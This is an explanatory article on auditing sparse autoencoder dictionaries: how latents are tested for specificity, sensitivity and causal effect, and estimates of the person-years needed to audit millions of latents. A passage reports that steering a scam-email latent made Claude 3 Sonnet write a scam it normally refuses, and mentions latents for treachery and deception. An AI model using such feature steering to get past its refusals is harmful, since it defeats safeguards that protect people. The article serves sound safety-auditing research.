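# Auditing Sparse Autoencoder Dictionaries with Millions of Latents: The Hours a Deep Dive Takes and the Alternatives

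## Latents, dictionaries and what a safety audit asks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few parts. Each part is a latent, and the latents of one SAE together form its dictionary. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or scam emails. This makes SAEs a possible tool for safety audits, in which someone examines a model for dangerous traits before others rely on it. Using them this way is difficult because dictionaries now run to tens of millions of latents, while the studies that have tested individual latents thoroughly cover only a handful.

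### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation, and passes it to the next layer. In Qwen3.5-27B, the list has 5,120 entries.

The entries make little sense one at a time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took apart a tiny language model at the AI company Anthropic, with one layer and 512 neurons, and came across a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text alike. They suspect superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which works because any one text involves only a few of the concepts. An SAE is an attempt to undo the mixing. It approximates the activation x by

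x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here b is a list of numbers that stays the same for every token. Each latent i has a direction d_i with as many entries as x. The number f_i(x), which is zero or positive, measures how active latent i is on this token. The SAE's encoder computes f_i(x) by taking a weighted sum of the entries of x − b, adding a constant and replacing any negative result with zero. The decoder adds up the directions, each multiplied by its f_i(x). Training sets all the weights, and nobody specifies the concepts in advance.

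Take a toy activation with three entries, x = (4.2, 4.9, 3.1), and a dictionary of five latents with b = (1, 1, 1). Suppose the encoder returns f = (0, 5, 0, 0, 2), and the two active latents have directions d₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and d₅ = (0, 0, 1). The reconstruction is

(1, 1, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (4, 5, 3),

which misses x by (0.2, −0.1, 0.1). If latent 2 is active on Arabic script and latent 5 on quotations, three opaque numbers have turned into "Arabic, and probably a quotation". The formula also gives the researcher something to pull on. Ablating latent 2 means subtracting 5 × d₂ from x and letting the model carry on from (1.2, 0.9, 3.1). Steering with it means putting some other number where the 5 was.

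A dictionary usually has far more directions than x has entries, so the same activation can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. Requiring sparsity, meaning that nearly all the f_i are zero, narrows the choice. Bricken and colleagues achieved sparsity by training the SAE to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the f_i. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest f_i for each token.

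To measure how much the reconstruction loses, researchers replace the true activation with it in the running model and see how much worse the model predicts text. In the one-layer model, 4,096 latents preserved 79% of what the layer contributes to prediction, and 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4, with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents spliced in, predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget.

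Many papers call a latent a "feature", but *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. A latent is a direction that an SAE has learned, while a feature is a concept that the language model supposedly represents. The distinction is useful in an audit because it is an open question whether any given dictionary's latents match the model's features.

### How large the dictionaries are

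Bigger dictionaries can improve reconstruction and capture rarer concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of three sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They observed that the rarer a concept was, the larger a dictionary generally had to be before the concept had its own latent. Gao and colleagues report that larger language models need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error.

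The giant dictionaries of 2024 were trained on closed models. Anyone can download the Gemma Scope 2 suite, which covers Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) announced it on 19 December and hopes that researchers will use it to "better audit and debug AI agents". The Qwen team followed with *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a downloadable suite for seven models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series.

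| Date | Source | Model and place | Latents per dictionary | Dead latents, where given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model, its 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 | 168 of 4,096 in the main run (4%) |
| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 1,048,576 | about 2% |
| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | the same | 4,194,304 | about 35% |
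| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | the same | 33,554,432 | about 65% |
| June 2024 | Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, five sixths of the way through | 16 million | 7% |
| December 2025 | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes, every layer | 16,000 to 1 million | |
| May 2026 | *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen models, every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 | "negligible" in almost all |

A dead latent never activates on the data examined, so there is nothing in it to audit. The largest Claude dictionary has about 12 million live latents. The GPT-4 dictionary is nominally half the size but has about 15 million, so it is the bigger job to audit. Gao and colleagues had seen up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures. They reduced that share by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.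 Keeping more latents alive improves the SAE but gives the auditor more to examine.

Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on how long one waits for it to fire. Both the Anthropic and the OpenAI team used a window of 10 million tokens. A latent for something that appears once in 50 million tokens would probably be counted as dead, even though a rare concept can still be harmful. Bricken and colleagues checked 100 million examples and found 168 dead latents and another 292 that were active on fewer than one example in a million. They could make sense of almost none of the 292 and judged them to be an artefact of training. Excluding both groups left 3,636 of the 4,096 latents for analysis.

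Each figure in the table is for one dictionary, which covers one location in one model. The Claude SAEs read a single middle layer, where the researchers expected to find abstract concepts. Covering a whole model takes many more latents. The widest Qwen dictionaries have only 131,072 latents each, but Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with a separate SAE for each, or about 6.3 million latents for one model at one sparsity setting. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three locations in every layer of Gemma 3, but they released the million-latent width for only four layers per model, and only on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

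### Labels, scored labels and deep dives

Researchers who say they have looked at a latent may have done very different amounts of work. Labelling the latent takes the least work. A program collects texts on which the latent is strongly active, and a language model writes a short description of what the texts have in common. The procedure does not check this description. The Qwen team recommends such labelling as a way to organise very large numbers of latents.

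A label's score measures how well a language model can use the label to predict when a latent is active. In the test that McDougall and colleagues use, a language model sees some sequences on which the latent is active and some on which it is not, and writes a label. It then receives the label with a shuffled list of sequences and has to pick out those on which the latent is active. Bricken and colleagues used a harder test, in which the model had to predict from the label alone how strongly the latent would respond to each token in 60 snippets of nine tokens. They compared these 540 predictions per latent with the true values by rank correlation. Tests like these don't measure how a latent affects the audited model's output, so a label can score well without describing that effect.

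A deep dive is a study of one latent over its whole range of activation. It measures specificity (how often the supposed concept is present when the latent is active) and sensitivity (how often the latent is active when the concept is present), and it uses ablation and steering to see what the latent causes. Researchers check the whole range because of experience with neurons, many of which seem to stand for one thing in the texts that activate them most but respond to several things at lower activations.

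Bricken and colleagues carried out such studies in detail for four latents, which respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. They say they picked these for convenience. A simple rule can recognise Arabic characters, but not text about fantasy games, let alone text in which somebody is waiting for the right moment to betray someone. Most concepts that matter to a safety audit are more like the last example.

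### Finding a dangerous latent and claiming there is none

A developer or a regulator might want two quite different things from an audit. One is to find a dangerous latent, if the auditor can. Templeton and colleagues did this repeatedly in Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a latent that is active on scam emails, and when they set it to ten times its highest observed value, the model wrote a scam email of the sort it refuses to write by default. Other latents responded to biological weapons, secrecy and treacherous turns. The rest of the dictionary hardly matters for a find like this, because a sound deep dive on the scam latent stays sound whatever the other 12 million latents contain.

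Templeton and colleagues warn, however, against reading much into the mere existence of such latents, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A model trained on many stories of betrayal will have some internal representation of betrayal. The researchers are more interested in when the latents activate, for instance whether they do so while the model answers questions about its own goals.

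The other request is for an absence claim, that the model, or at least the dictionary, contains no latent of a given dangerous kind. Templeton and colleagues do not make one, but they hope interpretability might serve as a "test set for safety", showing whether a model that behaved well in training will also behave well in use. It might also one day form part of an affirmative safety case, a positive argument that a system is safe. One of the claims they imagine is that suppressing certain latents and activating others "provides high assurance" that Claude will not give useful advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This assurance depends on an absence claim, because it holds only if no latent outside the controlled set leads to the same advice.

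The idea of auditing a model by listing everything it represents grew out of Anthropic's work on superposition. According to Bricken and colleagues (2023), *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) named three strategies for recovering a sparse and interpretable set of features from a network. One was dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. The space of a network's possible internal states grows exponentially with its size, and Bricken and colleagues saw no way to "understand, search or enumerate such a space" unless it splits into independent components that people can understand one at a time. If it does, a dictionary of 4,096 latents allows 2^4096 combinations of on and off, but a reader has only 4,096 latents to learn. If the list were complete and every entry understood, an auditor could check that a model does not represent something by reading the whole list.

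An audit can rule out dangerous latents only if it covers the whole dictionary, because any unread latent could be dangerous. Suppose a team gives deep dives to 1,000 latents of the largest Claude dictionary and finds nothing alarming. It has covered about 0.008% of the live latents. Finding a dangerous one would have been a result regardless of the rest, but finding none leaves nearly 12 million latents unaccounted for. Labels can cover all of them, but the claim that none is dangerous then depends on the worst labels, since a single dangerous latent with a bland description would make it false.

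Reading every latent in one dictionary would not complete an audit. The other layers have their own dictionaries, and McDougall and colleagues point out that when a feature is spread over several layers, SAEs trained on each layer separately may give an incomplete picture. Some concepts have no latent in a given dictionary, and Templeton and colleagues say in their abstract that their suite is incomplete. They also trained their SAEs on ordinary text that included no conversations in the format Claude uses with customers, the kind of text an auditor would care about most.

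A full list of features may not exist. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries from 512 latents to 4,096 and then 16,384, one latent for base64 became three and then many more, and one of the three responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. They conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would settle on an ideal set of features, but they allow that the "correct number" may not be a well-posed question. A dictionary whose latents keep splitting is still useful for finding features. But when an audit claims that a feature is absent, a broad, innocent-looking latent in a small dictionary might cover a narrow, dangerous one that only a larger dictionary would separate out.

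## What a deep dive on one latent involves

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues developed their procedure on a one-layer model, where a latent's effect on the output is easy to compute. Templeton and colleagues later applied parts of it to Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues tried to establish five claims about each latent they studied. Three concern its specificity, its sensitivity and its effect on the model's predictions. The other two are that the latent is more than a copy of one neuron and that a dictionary trained on a different model has a similar latent. Before running the tests, someone has to guess what the concept is and find a way to recognise it in text without using the latent.

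### From a guess to a proxy

Researchers guess what a latent represents by reading texts that activate it strongly or weakly, along with a list of the tokens it makes more likely. Latent 3450 in the main dictionary of 4,096 latents was active on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, so the researchers guessed that it represents Arabic script. If they had seen only the Arabic examples and guessed "the Arabic language", every Farsi sentence would later have counted as an error.

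A guess about what a latent represents has to be tested on texts other than the ones that suggested it, because any guess fits those. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, rates a description as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples.

Testing on millions of tokens takes an automatic detector, which Bricken and colleagues call a proxy. Theirs gives each string s the score

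log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

which is high when s would be much more probable in the supposed context than in the training data at large. They estimated P(s) by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in s. For base64 they treated the text as random characters, giving each of the 64 permitted characters a probability of 1/64 and any other character 10⁻¹⁰. For DNA they gave A, T, C and G a probability of 1/4 each.

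Arabic script has its own blocks of character codes, so a program can check whether a character is Arabic. Bayes' rule turns the score into log( P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) ). Arabic script makes up about 0.13% of the tokens, so an all-Arabic string scores log(1/0.0013), or about 6.6. If the string contains a single foreign character, the researchers set P(Arabic | s) to 10⁻¹⁰ and the score falls to about −16.4. Each token gets the highest score of any string that ends with it, because a latent may also respond to the preceding text. A known defect is that the rule counts a comma in the middle of an Arabic sentence as foreign, since other scripts use commas too.

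### Specificity over the whole range

Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens on which latent 3450 is active, about 620 times the 0.13% expected if its activity were unrelated to script. That rules out the usual kind of mixed neuron, since one that responded equally to Arabic, citations and HTTP requests would have a far lower percentage.

The share varies widely around that average, depending on how strongly the latent activates. Only 25% of the tokens are in Arabic script when the latent is barely active, compared with 98% when its activation is above 5. Someone who read only the texts with the strongest activations would have thought the latent was a nearly perfect Arabic detector. But 25% is still some 190 times the base rate, so the weak activations aren't pure noise.

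Templeton and colleagues, who saw the same decline in Claude 3 Sonnet, suggest several possible explanations for weak activations. A weak activation may express low confidence or a related idea, or it may be interference from latents pointing in similar directions. The SAE may also have learned the concept imperfectly, or the researchers' description may be slightly off. The tests so far don't distinguish between these explanations.

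This matters less if weak activations have little effect on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues weighted each token by its activation and found that most of the latent's total activation comes from Arabic text. In a one-layer model, that is a good reason to worry less about its activations on other text, because the latent's effect on the output is almost proportional to its activation. For deeper models, they offer heuristic arguments and admit that none is conclusive.

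### Sensitivity, and concepts that several latents share

Latent 3450 misses a good deal of Arabic. In a random sample of examples, it did not activate on five instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), but latent 3134 activated on all five. Many Arabic characters also take two tokens, and latent 3450 usually activates only on the last, while latent 3399 activates on the first. Because the dictionary covers the script with a group of latents, an auditor who monitored only latent 3450 would get an incomplete record of where Arabic occurs.

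The researchers measured the Pearson correlation between the latent's activation and the yes-or-no proxy over 40 million tokens and got 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For a rare concept, this correlation gives a lower bound on sensitivity, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent is active. If that share is r, the correlation can't be much above √r. A correlation of 0.74 therefore requires the latent to be active on at least about 55% of Arabic tokens (0.74 squared).

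The same figure also charges the latent with the proxy's mistakes, as the other three latents in the study show.

| Latent | Correlation with its proxy | Main reason for the shortfall | Correlation with its match in a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | Proxy too narrow | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other latents cover some of the tokens | 0.91 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | Perhaps a separate latent for the first half of split characters | 0.92 |
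| Base64 | 0.38 | Proxy too broad | 0.85 |

The DNA proxy accepts only unbroken runs of A, T, C and G, so it misses DNA written with spaces between triplets. The researchers read the examples where the latent and the proxy disagreed, and all but two were DNA or led into it. The base64 proxy matches too much, including hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F and have a different latent in the dictionary. This lowers the correlation between the base64 latent and its proxy to 0.38, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected a latent that the researchers consider quite specific. To tell whether the latent or the proxy is at fault, researchers have to read the examples where the two disagree.

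### What the latent causes

An SAE learns from activations alone, so a latent could reflect a regularity in the text that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model, which destroyed what it had learned, and training an SAE on the result. They still got latents for single tokens such as "span" and "file". Effects on the output are better evidence that the model uses a latent, because the SAE isn't trained on the output.

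The check that takes the least work is to multiply the latent's direction through the rest of the model. This gives each token in the vocabulary a logit weight, which is roughly how much the latent raises or lowers that token's chance of coming next. For latent 3450, nearly all the weights are near zero, and a small separate cluster of much higher weights consists of Arabic characters and pieces of them. Logit weights can overstate the latent's effect. They may be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, the latent may be active only where something else makes those tokens very unlikely, or the linear approximation of the rest of the model may be poor.

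Ablation deals with all three because it measures the change on actual text. When the researchers ablated latent 3450 at every token of a passage, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, and more so where the latent was more active. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks shared with other scripts.

Some ablation methods mix the effect of removing a latent with the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error. In the previous section's toy example, subtracting latent 2 from the activation (4.2, 4.9, 3.1) left (1.2, 0.9, 3.1). If an experimenter instead fed the model the reconstruction without latent 2, which is (1, 1, 3), the output would also change because of what the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the reconstruction error in place, as the 2023 procedure does. They also point out that a model may have redundant pathways,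 so that removing a latent the model really uses changes little. This could happen with Arabic script, which has several latents.

For steering, the researchers gave the model the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", held latent 3450 at its highest observed value and let the model continue. The continuation fitted the interpretation. This rules out the possibility that the latent accompanies Arabic text without contributing to it, but it doesn't prove that the model normally works this way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which an edit changed a model's answer through a component that is dormant without intervention. They advise comparing a steered latent with an edit of the same size elsewhere, and using values that occur naturally.

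### Single neurons and a second model

Bricken and colleagues checked whether a single neuron already responded to Arabic script, in which case the dictionary would have added nothing. They first looked for neurons with Arabic among their 20 most activating texts and found one, with a single Arabic example. They then examined the direction of latent 3450, which has coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons. The three largest in magnitude are negative. The contributions of these neurons could still cancel in a way that sharpens one neuron's response, so they also searched 40 million examples for the neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent's. That neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The correlation search is more reliable than inspecting the coefficients, because in earlier experiments it sometimes found a similar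 neuron that the coefficients had not revealed.

To test the last claim, they trained a second one-layer model on the same data from a different random starting point, then trained a dictionary on it. The latent in that dictionary that best matches latent 3450 correlates with it at 0.91, compared with a median of 0.72 for the dictionary as a whole. A latent that recurs this closely is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but it could be an artefact of the data or the architecture, which the two models share.

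The result also depends on whether one correlates activations or logit weights. The logit weights of the two Arabic latents correlate at only 0.23. Both latents raise Arabic tokens, but their weights on the rest of the vocabulary are close to random and dominate the correlation. One pair of latents, for abbreviations of the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, has an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative correlation between logit weights. Failure to find a match is also ambiguous. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), repeated training can recover the same subspace while the individual directions within it change, so another dictionary may divide the same concept differently among its latents.

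### Concepts that no rule can recognise

The 2023 paper describes its four latents as "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", since a few lines of code can recognise what they respond to. Even then, the base64 proxy went wrong. For latents that simple code can't recognise, the team relied on judgement. One author scored 412 activation ranges on a 14-point scale, with up to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for its fit with the activating tokens, 3 for its fit with the output and 3 for how specific it is.

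Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade how well the proposed descriptions of four latents in Claude 3 Sonnet matched the text that activated them. They drew roughly 1,000 activations per latent from the SAE's training data. A 0 means the description is irrelevant throughout, a 1 that it is only vaguely related, a 2 that it is loosely related to the highlighted words, and a 3 that it cleanly identifies them. The researchers checked a number of the grades by hand. The four latents respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure, and strong activations of all four got high grades. Weaker activations fit the descriptions less well. For example, the bridge latent responded a little to other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit latent to instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts.

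This keeps the specificity test over the whole range of activation but uses a grader instead of a likelihood ratio. A grader's errors are harder to predict than those of a likelihood ratio, whose formula shows how it can be wrong. A loose description can also score well because it is true of nearly everything the latent responds to. The researchers chose these four latents, too, for their straightforward interpretations.

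Scaling Monosemanticity also kept steering and took it further. With the bridge latent set to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper still uses ablation, but in another part of the study, to find which latents contribute to a particular answer. Instead of comparing each latent with neurons as a test, it surveys a random subset of the million-latent dictionary, where 82% of latents had no neuron in any earlier layer that correlated with them above 0.3. It does not set out to show that the four latents have matches in a second model.

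They tested sensitivity least thoroughly. They report that it was hard to measure rigorously at scale, because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias and because a latent may stand for something narrower than its description. Instead, they did a basic check and found that the bridge latent is strongly active on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages. This shows that the latent doesn't just detect the English name, but not how often it misses the bridge in ordinary text.

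Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured sensitivity without a proxy or a description in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. A language model reads 15 texts that activate a latent and writes ten similar ones, and the latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They tried this on a dictionary of a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Of 1,347 latents an automated test rated highly interpretable, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitations don't explain the misses, because human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, against 83% for genuine activating texts. But the method needs 15 examples from 2 million tokens, and this requirement and a second filter excluded 79% of the latents sampled. Rare latents, which may matter most in an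 audit, went untested.

A likely cause of such gaps is the sparsity penalty, which trains the autoencoder to use few latents. When a dictionary has latents for both mathematics and algebra, the penalty is lower if only the algebra latent fires on algebra. Wider dictionaries have more such specialised latents, and Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls as width grows. A broad latent for deception might likewise fail to fire on a kind of deception that has its own narrower latent.

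Abstract concepts are also easier to misidentify. Templeton and colleagues narrowed one down by hand, starting from a latent that was active on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. It responded to the same misspelling in C and Scheme, so it isn't specific to Python. It didn't respond to "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it isn't a general typo detector, and it responded to division by zero, so it isn't limited to spelling. They concluded that it represents errors in code, and steering supported this, since holding the latent at three times its maximum on correct code made the model invent an error message. They did not show that it covers every kind of code error, and they suspect that many other latents also represent code errors.

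Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used this kind of attack systematically. Earlier studies had found "reasoning" latents by comparing activations on step-by-step reasoning with activations on other text. Ma's team took the 100 latents with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent into text that contains no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became active. For the others, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of genuine reasoning that did not. No latent passed all the tests. The paper's definition of a reasoning latent is deliberately strict, and the result covers only latents found by comparing activations in this way.

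They also explain why an SAE might prefer the cue to the concept. Suppose that the activation on a reasoning text is a·v + b·g, where v is a direction for some recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and g is spread at random over n other directions. The penalty takes a fixed amount off every coefficient, so a single large one survives while many small ones vanish. If the penalty has strength λ, the share of g's squared length that the SAE recovers is on average at most

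√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√n / 2b.

For λ = 0.2b this comes to 48% when n is 100 and 0.3% when n is 900, even though the dictionary in their model contains all the right directions. Real SAE training is messier, and Ma and colleagues offer the theorem only as motivation. Their point about steering applies to any latent. Forcing a latent for "wait" to be active can make a model say "wait" more often and write more deliberately, even though the latent has nothing to do with reflection.

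### A checklist for published studies

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applies SAEs to a physics model and classifies latents by the tests they have passed. A latent associated with a concept is a candidate. It is validated if it holds up on new data and against matched controls, and causal if it then passes intervention tests. The questions below roughly follow that order. Most come from the 2023 procedure, and those about counterexamples and matched edits come from the later work. A study that answers all of them well meets the standard.

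1. Does the study say how the researchers chose the latent, and whether they chose it for being easy?
2. Did they test the description on texts other than the ones that suggested it?
3. Does the detector for the concept, whether a formula or a language model, work without looking at the latent, and did someone read the cases where the two disagree?
4. Does the study report specificity at weak as well as strong activations, and compare it with how common the concept is in the data?
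5. Does it measure sensitivity, and name the other latents that are active where this one is silent?
6. Did the researchers try texts that have the typical words without the concept, and paraphrases that have the concept without the words?
7. Did they ablate the latent on ordinary text, with the reconstruction error left in place?
8. If they steered with it, did they compare the result with an edit of equal size elsewhere, and look for side effects?
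9. Did they search for a single neuron that does the same, by correlation over a large sample?
10. Did they look for a match in a dictionary trained on another model, and say whether they compared activations or effects on the output?

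## How many hours a deep dive takes, and what a whole dictionary would cost

Nobody appears to have published how long a deep dive takes. Bricken and colleagues give no hours for any of their four deep dives, but they name seven people who joined a push to analyse many latents in detail. Several of the seven also built tools for it, such as the ablation code and the plots of activation strength. Bricken and colleagues also thank 18 others for exploring the dictionary at a "Feature Party".

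Anyone who wants a figure therefore has to add up guesses about each step. Two related kinds of work help keep the guesses sensible. In rating studies, people read the texts that activate a latent and judge whether it has a clear meaning. In circuit tracing, researchers work out how a set of latents produced a particular answer. Both take less time per latent than a deep dive because they leave out most of the tests.

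### Time spent rating latents

The four latents of 2023 were easy cases, so Bricken and colleagues also tested how clear an ordinary latent is. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He interpreted each one using the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely, then scored separate stretches of its activation range on the 14-point scale. A latent can still earn a point when some of its effects on the output don't fit the interpretation, as long as those effects are clearly weaker than the ones that do.

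The median score was 12 for the latents' intervals and 0 for the neurons. A 12 means Jermyn had a confident, specific interpretation that also made sense of the output, and a 0 means he could not form a hypothesis. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

He scored 412 intervals across 162 latents and neurons, about two and a half for each. The researchers say the sample is small because the approach is "labor intensive". If each interval took him five minutes, the scoring took about 34 hours, most of a working week, and he did not measure sensitivity or search for counterexamples.

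Later rating studies are of a similar size. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five raters judged 150 latents from one language model and seven raters judged 192 from another. Each rater wrote an explanation where they could find one, then chose "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" for whether the latent was interpretable. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 dictionaries, with examples from the whole activation range. The human check in *From Input to Output* (2026) used two annotators and 40 latents. Such studies usually report the number of raters and latents, but not how long the rating took.

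The closest logged times come from a study of fiction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each read 60 pairs of 450-word stories and rated every pair on six dimensions. The median time was 5.2 minutes per pair, and individual readers' medians ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes. The fastest reader kept a steady pace throughout, with no sign of rushing.

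Reading and rating 900 words in 5.2 minutes is about 170 words a minute. At that pace, a page of 20 snippets of 85 words each takes ten minutes, which is a reasonable guess for the time needed to rate one latent from a page of examples. It is probably too low for latents that respond to Farsi, C code or abstract algebra, which most people read more slowly than stories.

### Time spent tracing circuits

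Researchers who trace circuits have said more about how long their work takes. For a single prompt, they compute an attribution graph, a diagram of the latents that contributed to the model's answer and how they influenced one another. Somebody then reads the latents' example texts and groups latents with a shared meaning. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the result takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, gives about two hours per prompt for an experienced tracer, a figure he takes from a podcast by Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give one to two researcher-hours, citing an Anthropic paper. All three figures look like rules of thumb rather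 than logged times, and two of them come from Anthropic, but they roughly agree.

A graph contains many latents, so the time per latent is short. Patel and colleagues compared their automated method with 15 graphs that people had annotated by hand, grouping about 34 latents in each. Two hours spread over 34 latents is about three and a half minutes each, although the two-hour figure and the graphs come from different projects.

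Tracers can work at this speed because they can infer a lot from the prompt about what a latent is likely to be doing. A standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". If a latent is active there and its example texts mention Texas, the tracer puts it in the Texas group. Someone doing a deep dive would also have to find out whether the latent responds to texts about cattle and whether it misses half of all mentions of Texas, but the tracer doesn't need to know either.

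### Estimating the hours in a deep dive

Researchers do some of the work in a deep dive only once, because the same tools serve every latent. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes one such tool, which prepares the pages of examples that researchers read. It runs through 100 million tokens and records, for each of millions of latents, the tokens that activate it most strongly and ten times as many chosen at random from those that activate it. It then computes how the latent responds to the text around each token. Once the tool is running, preparing these pages for another latent takes researchers no extra effort.

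Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 members when it published that description. If all of them had worked only on tools for a full year, at 1,800 hours each, they would have spent 32,400 hours. That is 8,100 hours per latent for the four latents of 2023, but only about two minutes per latent for a million. For a large dictionary, then, nearly all of the hours go to the work that researchers repeat for every latent.

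The next table divides that repeated work into steps and gives the hours for each. No source gives these hours, so they are guesses for a trained researcher whose tools already work. The only measurement they use is the reading speed above.

| Step | Low: a script, such as Hebrew | Central: a nameable subject, such as transit infrastructure | High: an abstract concept, such as deception |
|---|---|---|---|
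| Read examples and write a description | 10 min | 0.5 h | 2 h |
| Build a detector for the concept | 10 min | 2 h | 8 h |
| Measure specificity over the whole range | 10 min | 1.5 h | 8 h |
| Measure sensitivity and find latents that share the concept | 10 min | 1.5 h | 8 h |
| Try counterexamples and paraphrases | 5 min | 1.5 h | 6 h |
| Ablate and steer, with controls | 5 min | 1.5 h | 4 h |
| Compare with neurons and with a second model | 5 min | 0.5 h | 1 h |
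| Write up, and have a second person check | 5 min | 1 h | 3 h |
| Total | 1 h | 10 h | 40 h |

The low column applies when most of the method can be reused from an earlier study. For example, the Hebrew detector is the Arabic one with a different block of character codes, and Bricken and colleagues say that their DNA analysis closely follows the Arabic one.

The central column is based on the method of Templeton and colleagues, who had Claude grade about 1,000 activations per latent and checked some of the grades by hand. An hour and a half is enough to read 180 snippets. In the high column, the researchers can't rely on a language model's grades, perhaps because the concept is subtle or they suspect the grader shares the audited model's blind spots. They read all 1,000 snippets themselves, which takes a little over eight hours.

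A deep dive can take more than forty hours. The most thorough study of this general kind concerns curve detectors, neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines at a particular angle. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) describes how the researchers finished by setting a blank network's weights by hand so that it would detect curves the way they believed InceptionV1 did. They then showed both networks the same artificial images and got closely similar responses. An audit would rarely need to go that far.

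It is also hard to tell in advance which column a latent belongs in. Several times, Bricken and colleagues came across latents that made no sense until they looked more closely.

### The cost of a whole dictionary

Multiplying these hours by the number of latents in a dictionary gives the following person-years, again at 1,800 hours a year. The ten-minute row includes only the time spent rating.

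| Time per latent | 4,096 latents | 1 million latents | 34 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.4 | 93 | 3,100 |
| 1 hour | 2.3 | 560 | 19,000 |
| 10 hours | 23 | 5,600 | 190,000 |
| 40 hours | 91 | 22,000 | 760,000 |

At the central estimate, an 18-person team would take about three centuries to audit a million latents. Fifty people finishing the same dictionary in one year would have 5.4 minutes per latent, about as long as readers in the fiction study spent on a pair of short stories. That is enough time to read ten snippets and write a one-sentence description of the latent, but not to test it.

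A full audit is more feasible for the small dictionary, which covers one layer of a toy model. Of its 4,096 latents, 3,636 remain after removing the dead and extremely rare ones. At ten hours each, auditing them would take 20 person-years, or a little over a year for a team of 18.

Anthropic had not published the number of layers in Claude 3 Sonnet, so Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, supposed 100 and asked readers to imagine doing all of the work 100 times. He expected software to do most of the analysis but thought it would still be expensive. The Qwen suite has 6.3 million latents for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which would take 35,000 person-years at ten hours each.

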